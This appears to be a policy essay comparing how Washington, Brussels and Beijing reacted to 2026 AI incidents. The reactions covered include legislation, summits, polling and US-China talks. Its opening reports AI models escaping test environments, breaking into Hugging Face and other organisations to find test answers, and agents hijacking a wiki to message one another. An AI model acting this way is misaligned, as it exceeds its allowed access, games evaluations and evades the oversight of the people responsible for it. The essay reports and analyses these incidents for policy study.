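In mid-July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know which model was responsible. The agent had taken tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. They had left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

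Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies paused some of their evaluations. In August, researchers reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around a test environment from Britain's AI Security Institute. Thorbecke credits an American company, Frontier Security, with the finding, so the institute may have supplied only the environment.

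An incident from May came to light in early September. OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Newsday, 2026) that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of readers was probably smaller, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times.

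Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) argues that this support from a current employee made Coxon harder for Congress to ignore than earlier insiders. But Coxon's posts contained a forecast and a judgement of two companies' conduct, and disclosed no new incident. Their audience had already been reading about escaped agents for seven weeks.

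### One disclosure in three capitals

Officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing learned of the Hugging Face break-in at about the same time, so their responses are unusually easy to compare. The table shows days since OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

| | Washington | Brussels | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public response | 2 days | 10 days | 3 days in the Party press, 55 in a policy document |
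| Its form | The White House monitors the incident; two members of Congress introduce a bill | Commission officials confirm that they are talking to both companies | A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website; later, version 3.0 of the AI safety framework |
| Main later step | Voluntary accord with six companies (day 70) | Questions to developers from late August; formal investigations in preparation by December | Further work on AI legislation |
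| Level reached by early December | Mentions and voluntary promises | First steps to enforce an existing duty | Mentions in guidance that binds nobody |
| Already under way | Shutdown proposals; voluntary testing of models | The duty itself, and the date on which enforcement began | Two earlier frameworks; guidelines for agents; Xi's speech of 17 July |

Washington responded fastest. Revell (2026) reported on 23 July, in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, that the White House was watching the case, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. Legislators rarely put together a bipartisan bill in two days, and the idea was already in circulation. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic had told the BBC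 in June that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

The administration had initially asked OpenAI to restrict the release of one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, until the company could give assurances about its cybersecurity safeguards, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Those safeguards were meant to stop people from misusing the model, but they were little help in July because OpenAI had relaxed them for its own test.

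Speed did not lead to a law. On 21 September Trump dismissed fears that "AI is going to kill us" and wrote that the Justice Department would "rein things in" if necessary. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, preferred to rely on lawsuits and told Congress that AI companies should get no exemption from liability. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes Barack Obama's reply that Americans do not treat airlines, drug companies or food companies that way. Eight days after Trump's post, the companies signed the White House accord.

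Coxon's effect on Congress is hard to determine. Bernie Sanders promised legislation the day after the resignation, but he had announced his ban on superintelligence six days earlier. The News International credits Coxon with bringing Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune together behind a bill that would let regulators block catastrophically dangerous models. But this is one outlet's account, published four days after the posts, and the senators had probably been negotiating for longer.

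OpenAI and Anthropic privately briefed the Commission before they went public, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Officials confirmed the briefings on 31 July, two days before they gained the power to impose fines. On 30 July, before that confirmation, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence", as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

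The AI Act had set the date for those powers long before the break-in, and the Commission already planned to use them. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier had said that from August it would secure access to Anthropic's Mythos model if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The incidents changed what officials asked about. In September Regnier told reporters asking about the German wiki that it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost", according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). OpenAI had to file an incident report, and Regnier warned that such reports must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. By October the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU, Stanciuc reports.

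After the *Qiushi* commentary, a newspaper of China's science ministry published a long report on 29 August that drew heavily on Western coverage, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. TC260 publishes its framework every September, so the incidents probably influenced the new passages on escaped models more than the publication date.

Chinese officials had an incident involving a Chinese model, Kimi K3. But the commerce ministry's statement that summer on Moonshot, the model's developer, responded to American accusations that the company had copied US models to build it, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. A model that gets around a test environment abroad is also easier to overlook than one that breaks into a company at home.

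By early December, none of the three central governments had adopted a new binding duty on loss of control. The Commission went furthest because it already had a law to enforce. The White House had only voluntary agreements, and its accord after the incidents was also voluntary.

### Different remedies from the same event

David Sacks used the attack on Hugging Face to argue for fewer restrictions before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model for its defence, and Sacks concluded from this that the guardrails on American models had "impaired defensive security". Three days later, Lieu cited the same break-in as a reason to give officials a shutdown power. Both proposed a remedy they already favoured for a new problem, much as the transit advocates described by John Kingdon did.

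Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, drew a different lesson from a Chinese model helping an American company against an American attacker. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observes that the incident interrupted a debate held almost entirely "in the language of competition", and that few of the policy tools from that debate would help with a misaligned model. For example, a US ban on Chinese models would not have stopped OpenAI's model.

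Older disasters suggest that four and a half months is too soon to conclude that the incident won't lead to legislation. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act, even though it had already been arguing about liability for oil spills for some 15 years. American safety groups were ready to use the AI incident, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland found in *After Disaster* (1997) that events have more effect when organised groups are ready to use them.

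But the Exxon Valdez spill also left oil-covered birds, ruined fisheries and a clean-up bill, while the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and left nothing to photograph. People could see the break-in as a warning about superintelligence or as a badly run cybersecurity test. The evidence supports the modest claim that incidents bring forward existing proposals and make official language more specific. It is still unknown whether they can produce a new law on their own.

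### How worried people are

Pollsters rarely put the same question to Americans, Europeans and Chinese people. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, including the United States and nine EU countries, but not China. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the public relations firm Edelman, included China, but Germany was the only EU country it covered. The polling company Ipsos covered all three places in its 2024 *AI Monitor*.

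| Survey | Sample | What people said | United States | EU countries | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | 5,023 Americans; national samples elsewhere | More concerned than excited about AI | 50% | Italy 50%, Greece 47% | Not included |
| Edelman, 2025 | About 1,000 people per country, online | Trust AI | 32% | Germany 39% | 87% |
| Ipsos, 2024 | Up to about 1,000 people per country, online | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 39% | Netherlands 36% | 83% |

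None of these questions mentions loss of control. Someone who is "more concerned than excited" may be thinking about a job, a child's homework or a forged video. European surveys have the same limitation. In a Eurobarometer poll of about 26,000 people, published in February 2025, 84% agreed with a statement that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency.

American pollsters have asked about extinction more directly. YouGov found that 37% of Americans were concerned in March 2025 that AI might end the human race, and 43% a few months later. The higher figure of 63% in the poll from around September 2026 isn't directly comparable, because it includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk, whether or not they were concerned about it. Concern was also already rising a year before the break-ins of summer 2026, so those incidents may not explain the higher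 figure.

People can also worry about AI without making it a political priority. Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In 2025, computers and technology made up about 1% or less of the answers, although half of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. A worried voter may still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration, and most politicians know this.

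### Why Chinese respondents are more optimistic

Many Chinese adults have watched their incomes rise along with new technology, from mobile payments to high-speed trains, so they have reason to expect AI to help them too. The government promotes AI as a source of growth, and state media carry fewer warnings about it than American media do. People who trust the state to manage a technology may also see less need to worry about it. The survey that Brian Tse of Concordia AI cites also found confidence that people could control AGI.

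Censorship cannot fully explain China's optimism about AI, because such optimism seems to be common in much of Asia. In the Ipsos poll, 80% of Indonesians and 77% of Thais saw more benefits than drawbacks, nearly as many as in China. In Pew's poll, only 16% of people in South Korea, a rich democracy with a free press, were more concerned than excited.

The Chinese figures still need caution. Ipsos warns that its online samples in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and such people probably have more to gain from AI. Some respondents may also hide their views. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested for this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) with a list experiment, in which researchers show people several statements and ask only how many they agree with. Half the sample gets one extra, sensitive statement.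 If the average is 2.0 without it and 2.6 with it, about 60% agree with it, and no individual has had to say so.

More than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when the researchers asked them directly, but support fell to between 50% and 70% in the list experiments. AI is a much less dangerous subject than the Party, so the bias should be smaller. Subtracting even 40 points from Edelman's 87% would leave 47% of Chinese respondents trusting AI, compared with 32% of Americans. The difference in optimism is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

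### Familiarity with AI

American survey figures don't suggest that use alone makes people more worried about AI. According to Pew, the share of adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% in early 2025, while the share who were more concerned than excited about AI went from 52% to 50%. The big increase in concern came earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and most people had only heard about it.

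Use grew even faster in China. The official internet statistics centre, CNNIC, counted 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024 and 515 million six months later. No comparable public debate about losing control of AI followed. In the EU, Eurostat found that about a third of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025. The share in Italy was only about a fifth, and Italians were among the most worried people in Pew's survey. Americans are just as worried but use AI much more, so worry is not consistently lower where AI is more familiar.

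Pew found that people who had heard a lot about AI tended to be more excited about it. But this does not prove that experience makes people calmer, because people who like a technology are more likely to read about it and try it.

ChatGPT's release had a clearer effect on specialists and officials. In China, the investor Lee Kai-Fu had mostly discussed deepfakes and bias before 2023, according to Sixth Tone. In November 2023, he proposed that at least a fifth of AI researchers should work on safety. Beijing's city government called for benchmarks to evaluate the safety of AI systems. The first wave of popular AI products thus helped put AI safety on the agenda in China without much public alarm.

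An agent that deletes a folder after its owner told it to stop might make the owner feel a loss of control, which a chatbot that invents a recipe would not. Thorbecke notes that China's non-technical public was willing to try agents during a short craze for one called OpenClaw. If millions of people have small accidents with agents, they may find specialists' warnings about losing control easier to believe, or they may dismiss the accidents as ordinary software bugs.

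### Jobs, children and electricity

Everyday use of AI does seem to create political pressure, but mostly about issues other than losing control of it. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 Americans, 71% worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, 77% that people would use it to cause political chaos, and 61% about the electricity it consumes.

Lawmakers and regulators have acted faster on some of these everyday concerns. In October 2025 Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children that they are not speaking to a person. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules on chatbots that imitate people, including measures against emotional dependence. Parents can describe the harm in both cases, and a company can fix at least some of it without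 changing how it builds frontier models.

Concern about these subjects can also draw attention to loss of control. For example, the unions and parents' groups that joined the Future of Life Institute's declaration signed a text about keeping humans in charge. Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, nine months before he announced the proposed ban on superintelligence, and both proposals would slow the same companies. A senator who already opposes the industry over electricity loses little by criticising it on other grounds too.

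Everyday concerns about AI can also crowd out fears of losing control. A state legislature has limited time for AI, and members who spend it on chatbots and electricity bills may feel they have dealt with the subject. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that by 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, New York's governor had issued a one-year moratorium on data centre permits. That measure was binding, while the AI Kill Switch Act was still a bill four months later.

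### What Americans voted on in November

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first big electoral test after the incidents. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, and voters sided against the industry everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

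These votes are good evidence that people will vote on AI when it affects the place where they live, but poor evidence that they were voting on loss of control, which was not on the ballots. Some voters may have had both in mind, but the results don't distinguish those who fear superintelligence from those who dislike the noise of cooling fans.

Candidate races are even harder to interpret. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so the result can be explained without AI. The industry's political committees did not always campaign on AI. An early advertisement against Alex Bores attacked his former job at the data company Palantir and the company's work for immigration enforcement. Its sponsors evidently doubted that the RAISE Act would lose him votes.

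Shortly before the election, an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue. Some people who voted against data centers had therefore probably asked a chatbot for help first. Europeans do not elect a new Parliament until 2029, and China has no competitive national elections, so the American ballots are the only direct test so far. A developer could satisfy many of those voters fairly cheaply by paying for its own power plant and using less water, without changing how it tests its models.

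## Do national debates feed or block one another?

National governments have to consider that a rival abroad may ignore any limit they set at home, whereas someone who votes against a data centre because of the electricity bill has no need to think about China. Foreign warnings about AI can also persuade officials that a danger is real or make them suspect that a competitor is trying to hold them back.

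### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections from within his own party. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They divided over remedies on the second day, when a smaller group that included the United States and the EU but not China agreed with leading companies that governments should help to test new models before release.

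| Summit | Emphasis | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Limits on severe risk, plus innovation and inclusion | Signed | Attended but did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, jobs, energy use and access | Refused | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spreading the benefits of AI | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

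In Seoul, ministers said that models pose a severe risk if they evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, also promised to define in advance which risks they would consider intolerable. This method has since spread to the EU's code of practice, which now requires companies to set such limits, and to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose red lines serve the same purpose.

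The organisers called the first meeting a "Safety" summit, the one in Paris an "Action" summit and the one in Delhi an "Impact" summit. We can infer little about views on loss of control from the American refusal to sign in Paris or the agreement in Delhi, because both statements were mostly about other subjects. By Delhi, countries were signing largely because the statements left out loss of control, the concern that had prompted the summits.

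### A sentence that moved from Washington to Beijing

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, still covers more of the original subject. It gives officials and scientists a common way to distinguish misuse from malfunction, and a definition of loss of control that people in Beijing and Brussels can both cite.

A clearer case of borrowing involves Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the first AI safety framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published eleven months later. The order's list of threats to security, the economy and public health included models that make it much easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons of mass destruction, and models that automatically find and exploit software flaws in a wide range of targets.

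TC260's passage on "dual-use" technology lists the same three areas of harm as the American order. Like the order, it then warns that non-experts could more easily design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it adds missiles to the list. Both texts then warn of automated attacks on a wide range of targets. TC260 does not cite the order, but it uses the same four verbs in the same sequence, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

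That passage omits the order's third example, a model that evades human control through deception. TC260 dealt with loss of control separately, at the end of its list and in its own words. It also adopted the order's description of misuse without the legal reporting duty that the order attached to it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A government gives up almost nothing by adopting a phrase, but it might lose a lead by slowing AI development. Whether slowing down makes sense depends on what the other side does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment is among those who think the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives each country a score from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

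| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US slows down** | US 3, China 3 | US 1, China 4 |
| **The US races** | US 4, China 1 | US 2, China 2 |

If China slows down, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. The United States therefore does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for China because its payoffs are the same. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

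The result needs several assumptions:

- Each country would rather lead alone than have both be careful.
- Neither can check what the other is doing, and nobody can enforce a promise between them.
- They choose only once. In reality developers release new models every few weeks, and restraint can last in a repeated game if each side quickly notices cheating and responds to it.
- Each country acts as a single player, although Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang want different things, as do China's internet regulator and its industry ministry.

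Loss of control bears on the first assumption. Suppose that racing by either country, or by both, creates a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 20 points. That is an expected loss of 2 points for everyone:

0.10 × 20 = 2

A country that races alone now gets 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it would get from joint restraint. If both race, each gets 0, and a country that slows down while the other races gets −1. Each country therefore does best to slow down if the other does and to race if it doesn't. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare. Neither side gains by cheating on joint restraint, so each only needs assurance that the other is slowing down, which inspection can provide.

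The scores are invented, so they can't show which game the two countries are in, but they help explain the American argument. An official who considers the danger a hoax sees the first game, and Amodei sees something closer to the second. In a mixed case, where Washington believed in the danger and Beijing did not, Washington would expect Beijing to race and would do best to race as well (0 instead of −1). American policy therefore depends partly on whether China's official concern is sincere, and on whether Americans can tell.

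Individuals can feel the same pressure. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialist work within a year, wrote on his blog that he does not stop because other companies' models would end his career anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that the post went viral.

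### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for China's eventual cooperation in pacing AI and for Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, two aims that are hard to combine. He hoped the restrictions would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

China's reply to the essay came within two days. *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an editorial in Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as if it were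 White House policy. The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and said all parties should work together (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Chinese commentators gave more specific reasons for their distrust. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, saw a contradiction in asking for China's help while trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suspected that Anthropic wanted protection from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Liu Shaoshan, who runs a robotics programme in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains from describing AI as decisive for civilisation because governments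 then treat the company as "strategic infrastructure". Liu still thought long-term risks deserved serious attention.

The commercial argument is much the same as the one David Sacks makes in Washington. The newspaper supported it with American and British sources, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who had accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Chinese readers can thus find American doubts about the warnings as easily as the warnings themselves.

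Xiang's objection is the stronger one. Amodei offered China joint restraint once verification allowed it, after a period in which the American lead would grow. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as 1 point now and perhaps 3 later in the payoff table. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing has an obvious question about cooperating on frontier safety while the United States restricts China's computing power: "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

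Fears about AI may also have contributed to the chip controls. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, members of the Biden administration became more worried about AGI after the release of ChatGPT. Many in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. They concluded that the United States should slow China down by limiting its access to chips. This cannot explain why the policy began, since Biden's first sweeping controls date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, but it may explain why officials kept tightening them. If so, American worry about powerful AI helped to justify the controls that now make Chinese readers doubt that this worry is sincere.

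Zhang distinguishes two groups of sceptics in China. Political analysts in Beijing look for financial interests and coordinated plots, and often miss how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. Engineers used to feel they had much in common with their American colleagues, and have reacted angrily to learning that some of them want to contain China. In one post, Liu Shengyu compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang finds the comparison abhorrent, but reports that the post received overwhelming support in online forums and sympathetic coverage in large Chinese media outlets. These engineers are the people American safety researchers would most need to persuade.

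China's government may still agree about the danger. TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, which warns about recursive self-improvement, on 14 September, the same day that Guo complained of fearmongering. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). In the same article, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms. Rivalry seems to have blocked the proposed remedy but done little to stop the worry from spreading.

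The exchange between Amodei and Beijing also strengthens opponents of restraint in the US and China. Americans who say that China will never slow down can quote Beijing's reply, and Chinese commentators who say that the warnings are a pretext for containing China can quote Amodei.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Ten days after the exchange over Amodei's essay, Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating. The two leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit. The two governments described the September results almost identically, but their accounts of the November meeting have much less in common.

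| | American officials | Chinese government and state media |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
| Incidents (September) | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of the term |
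| Human control (November) | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi said that AI should always remain under human control; no mention of military AI |

The disagreement over the name is odd but fairly harmless. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI agreement seventh of eight items.

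The incident channel could matter more. If an agent escaped from a Chinese company's test and entered an American power company's network, American officials might mistake this for a state attack. A quick call from Beijing could prevent retaliation and help both sides stop the agent. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about, and Washington still relies largely on companies to tell it about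 them.

The White House set a limit on the talks from the start. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting are harder to reconcile. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails and adds that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither guardrails nor the exchange scheduled for that month. It reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety, but includes no remark by Trump about AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Only one side's press describes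 the agreement, and its terms have not been published, so it does not yet amount to much.

The statement on military AI comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it to CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It would go further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. The statement also concerns only what commanders delegate to machines, so it would not cover a civilian model that breaks out of a company's test.

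Meanwhile the dispute over chips got worse. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new American rule took effect requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the improvement in relations. The rule closes a gap that Amodei had complained about in September. Trump had rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, but the administration moved towards Amodei's position on Chinese access to chips.

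### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Other governments tried to make progress without waiting for Washington and Beijing. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. Some of the most important American developers therefore joined an international agreement without their own government.

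Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). No country has had to accept or refuse yet, but the United States will very likely refuse. Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

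China speaks more warmly of the UN but has also built its own institution. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* counts 29 founding signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has no major Western democracy as a member. The organization mainly helps poorer countries with AI infrastructure and skills, and it works alongside the UN process rather than within it. Membership is therefore a better sign of a country's diplomatic alignment than of its fear of losing control of AI.

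### What climate policy suggests

Chan uses the history of climate policy to ask what might persuade Beijing. China was a founding member of the UN's climate science panel in 1988, yet for years it resisted binding limits on emissions. One pressing reason was a shortage of electricity. In the 1980s and 1990s, peak demand often exceeded supply by 10% to 20%, and rolling blackouts were common in parts of the country. Some influential Chinese commentators also alleged a "low-carbon conspiracy" by the West to slow China's development. Global Times now writes something very similar about Amodei.

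Chan traces the change to a four-year study by twelve Chinese government agencies. Their National Assessment Report on Climate Change, published in 2006, found that warming was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply, partly through worse droughts. Leaders began to treat climate change as China's own problem. Talk of a conspiracy stopped after 2011, when the government made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan, though Chan notes that censorship may have contributed.

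If AI follows the same path, more American essays will have little effect, but a Chinese study of failures in Chinese models could have a large one. Chan adds that officials could take such failures seriously without believing that superintelligence is near. MiniMax has already found one in its M4 model that a study could examine.

The dates suggest that even this would be slow. In 2007, a year after the assessment, President Hu Jintao was still arguing that rich countries should cut emissions first and that developing countries' top priority was growth. China did not set a date for its emissions to peak until 2014, eight years after the assessment, in a joint announcement with Barack Obama. That is a very long time for people who expect AI to run months-long research projects by mid-2028. It is also hard to separate the effect of the evidence from that of money, because the conspiracy theory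 faded just as solar panels and batteries were becoming a national industry. Banks and hospitals may pay extra for reliable agents, but nobody has yet found an AI safety product that could benefit Chinese factories as much as solar panels did.

Three differences also weaken the comparison between climate change and AI. People can count droughts and crop losses before the worst climate damage arrives, but a severe loss of control of AI might come with few smaller losses to measure first. China's emission cuts do some good even if other countries keep polluting, but one misaligned AI system could undo everyone else's caution. Foreign pressure on China over climate came with money, as rich countries paid for thousands of Chinese projects through the Kyoto Protocol's carbon market. By contrast, the American executive who asked for China's cooperation on AI also asked Washington to stop chip sales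 to China.
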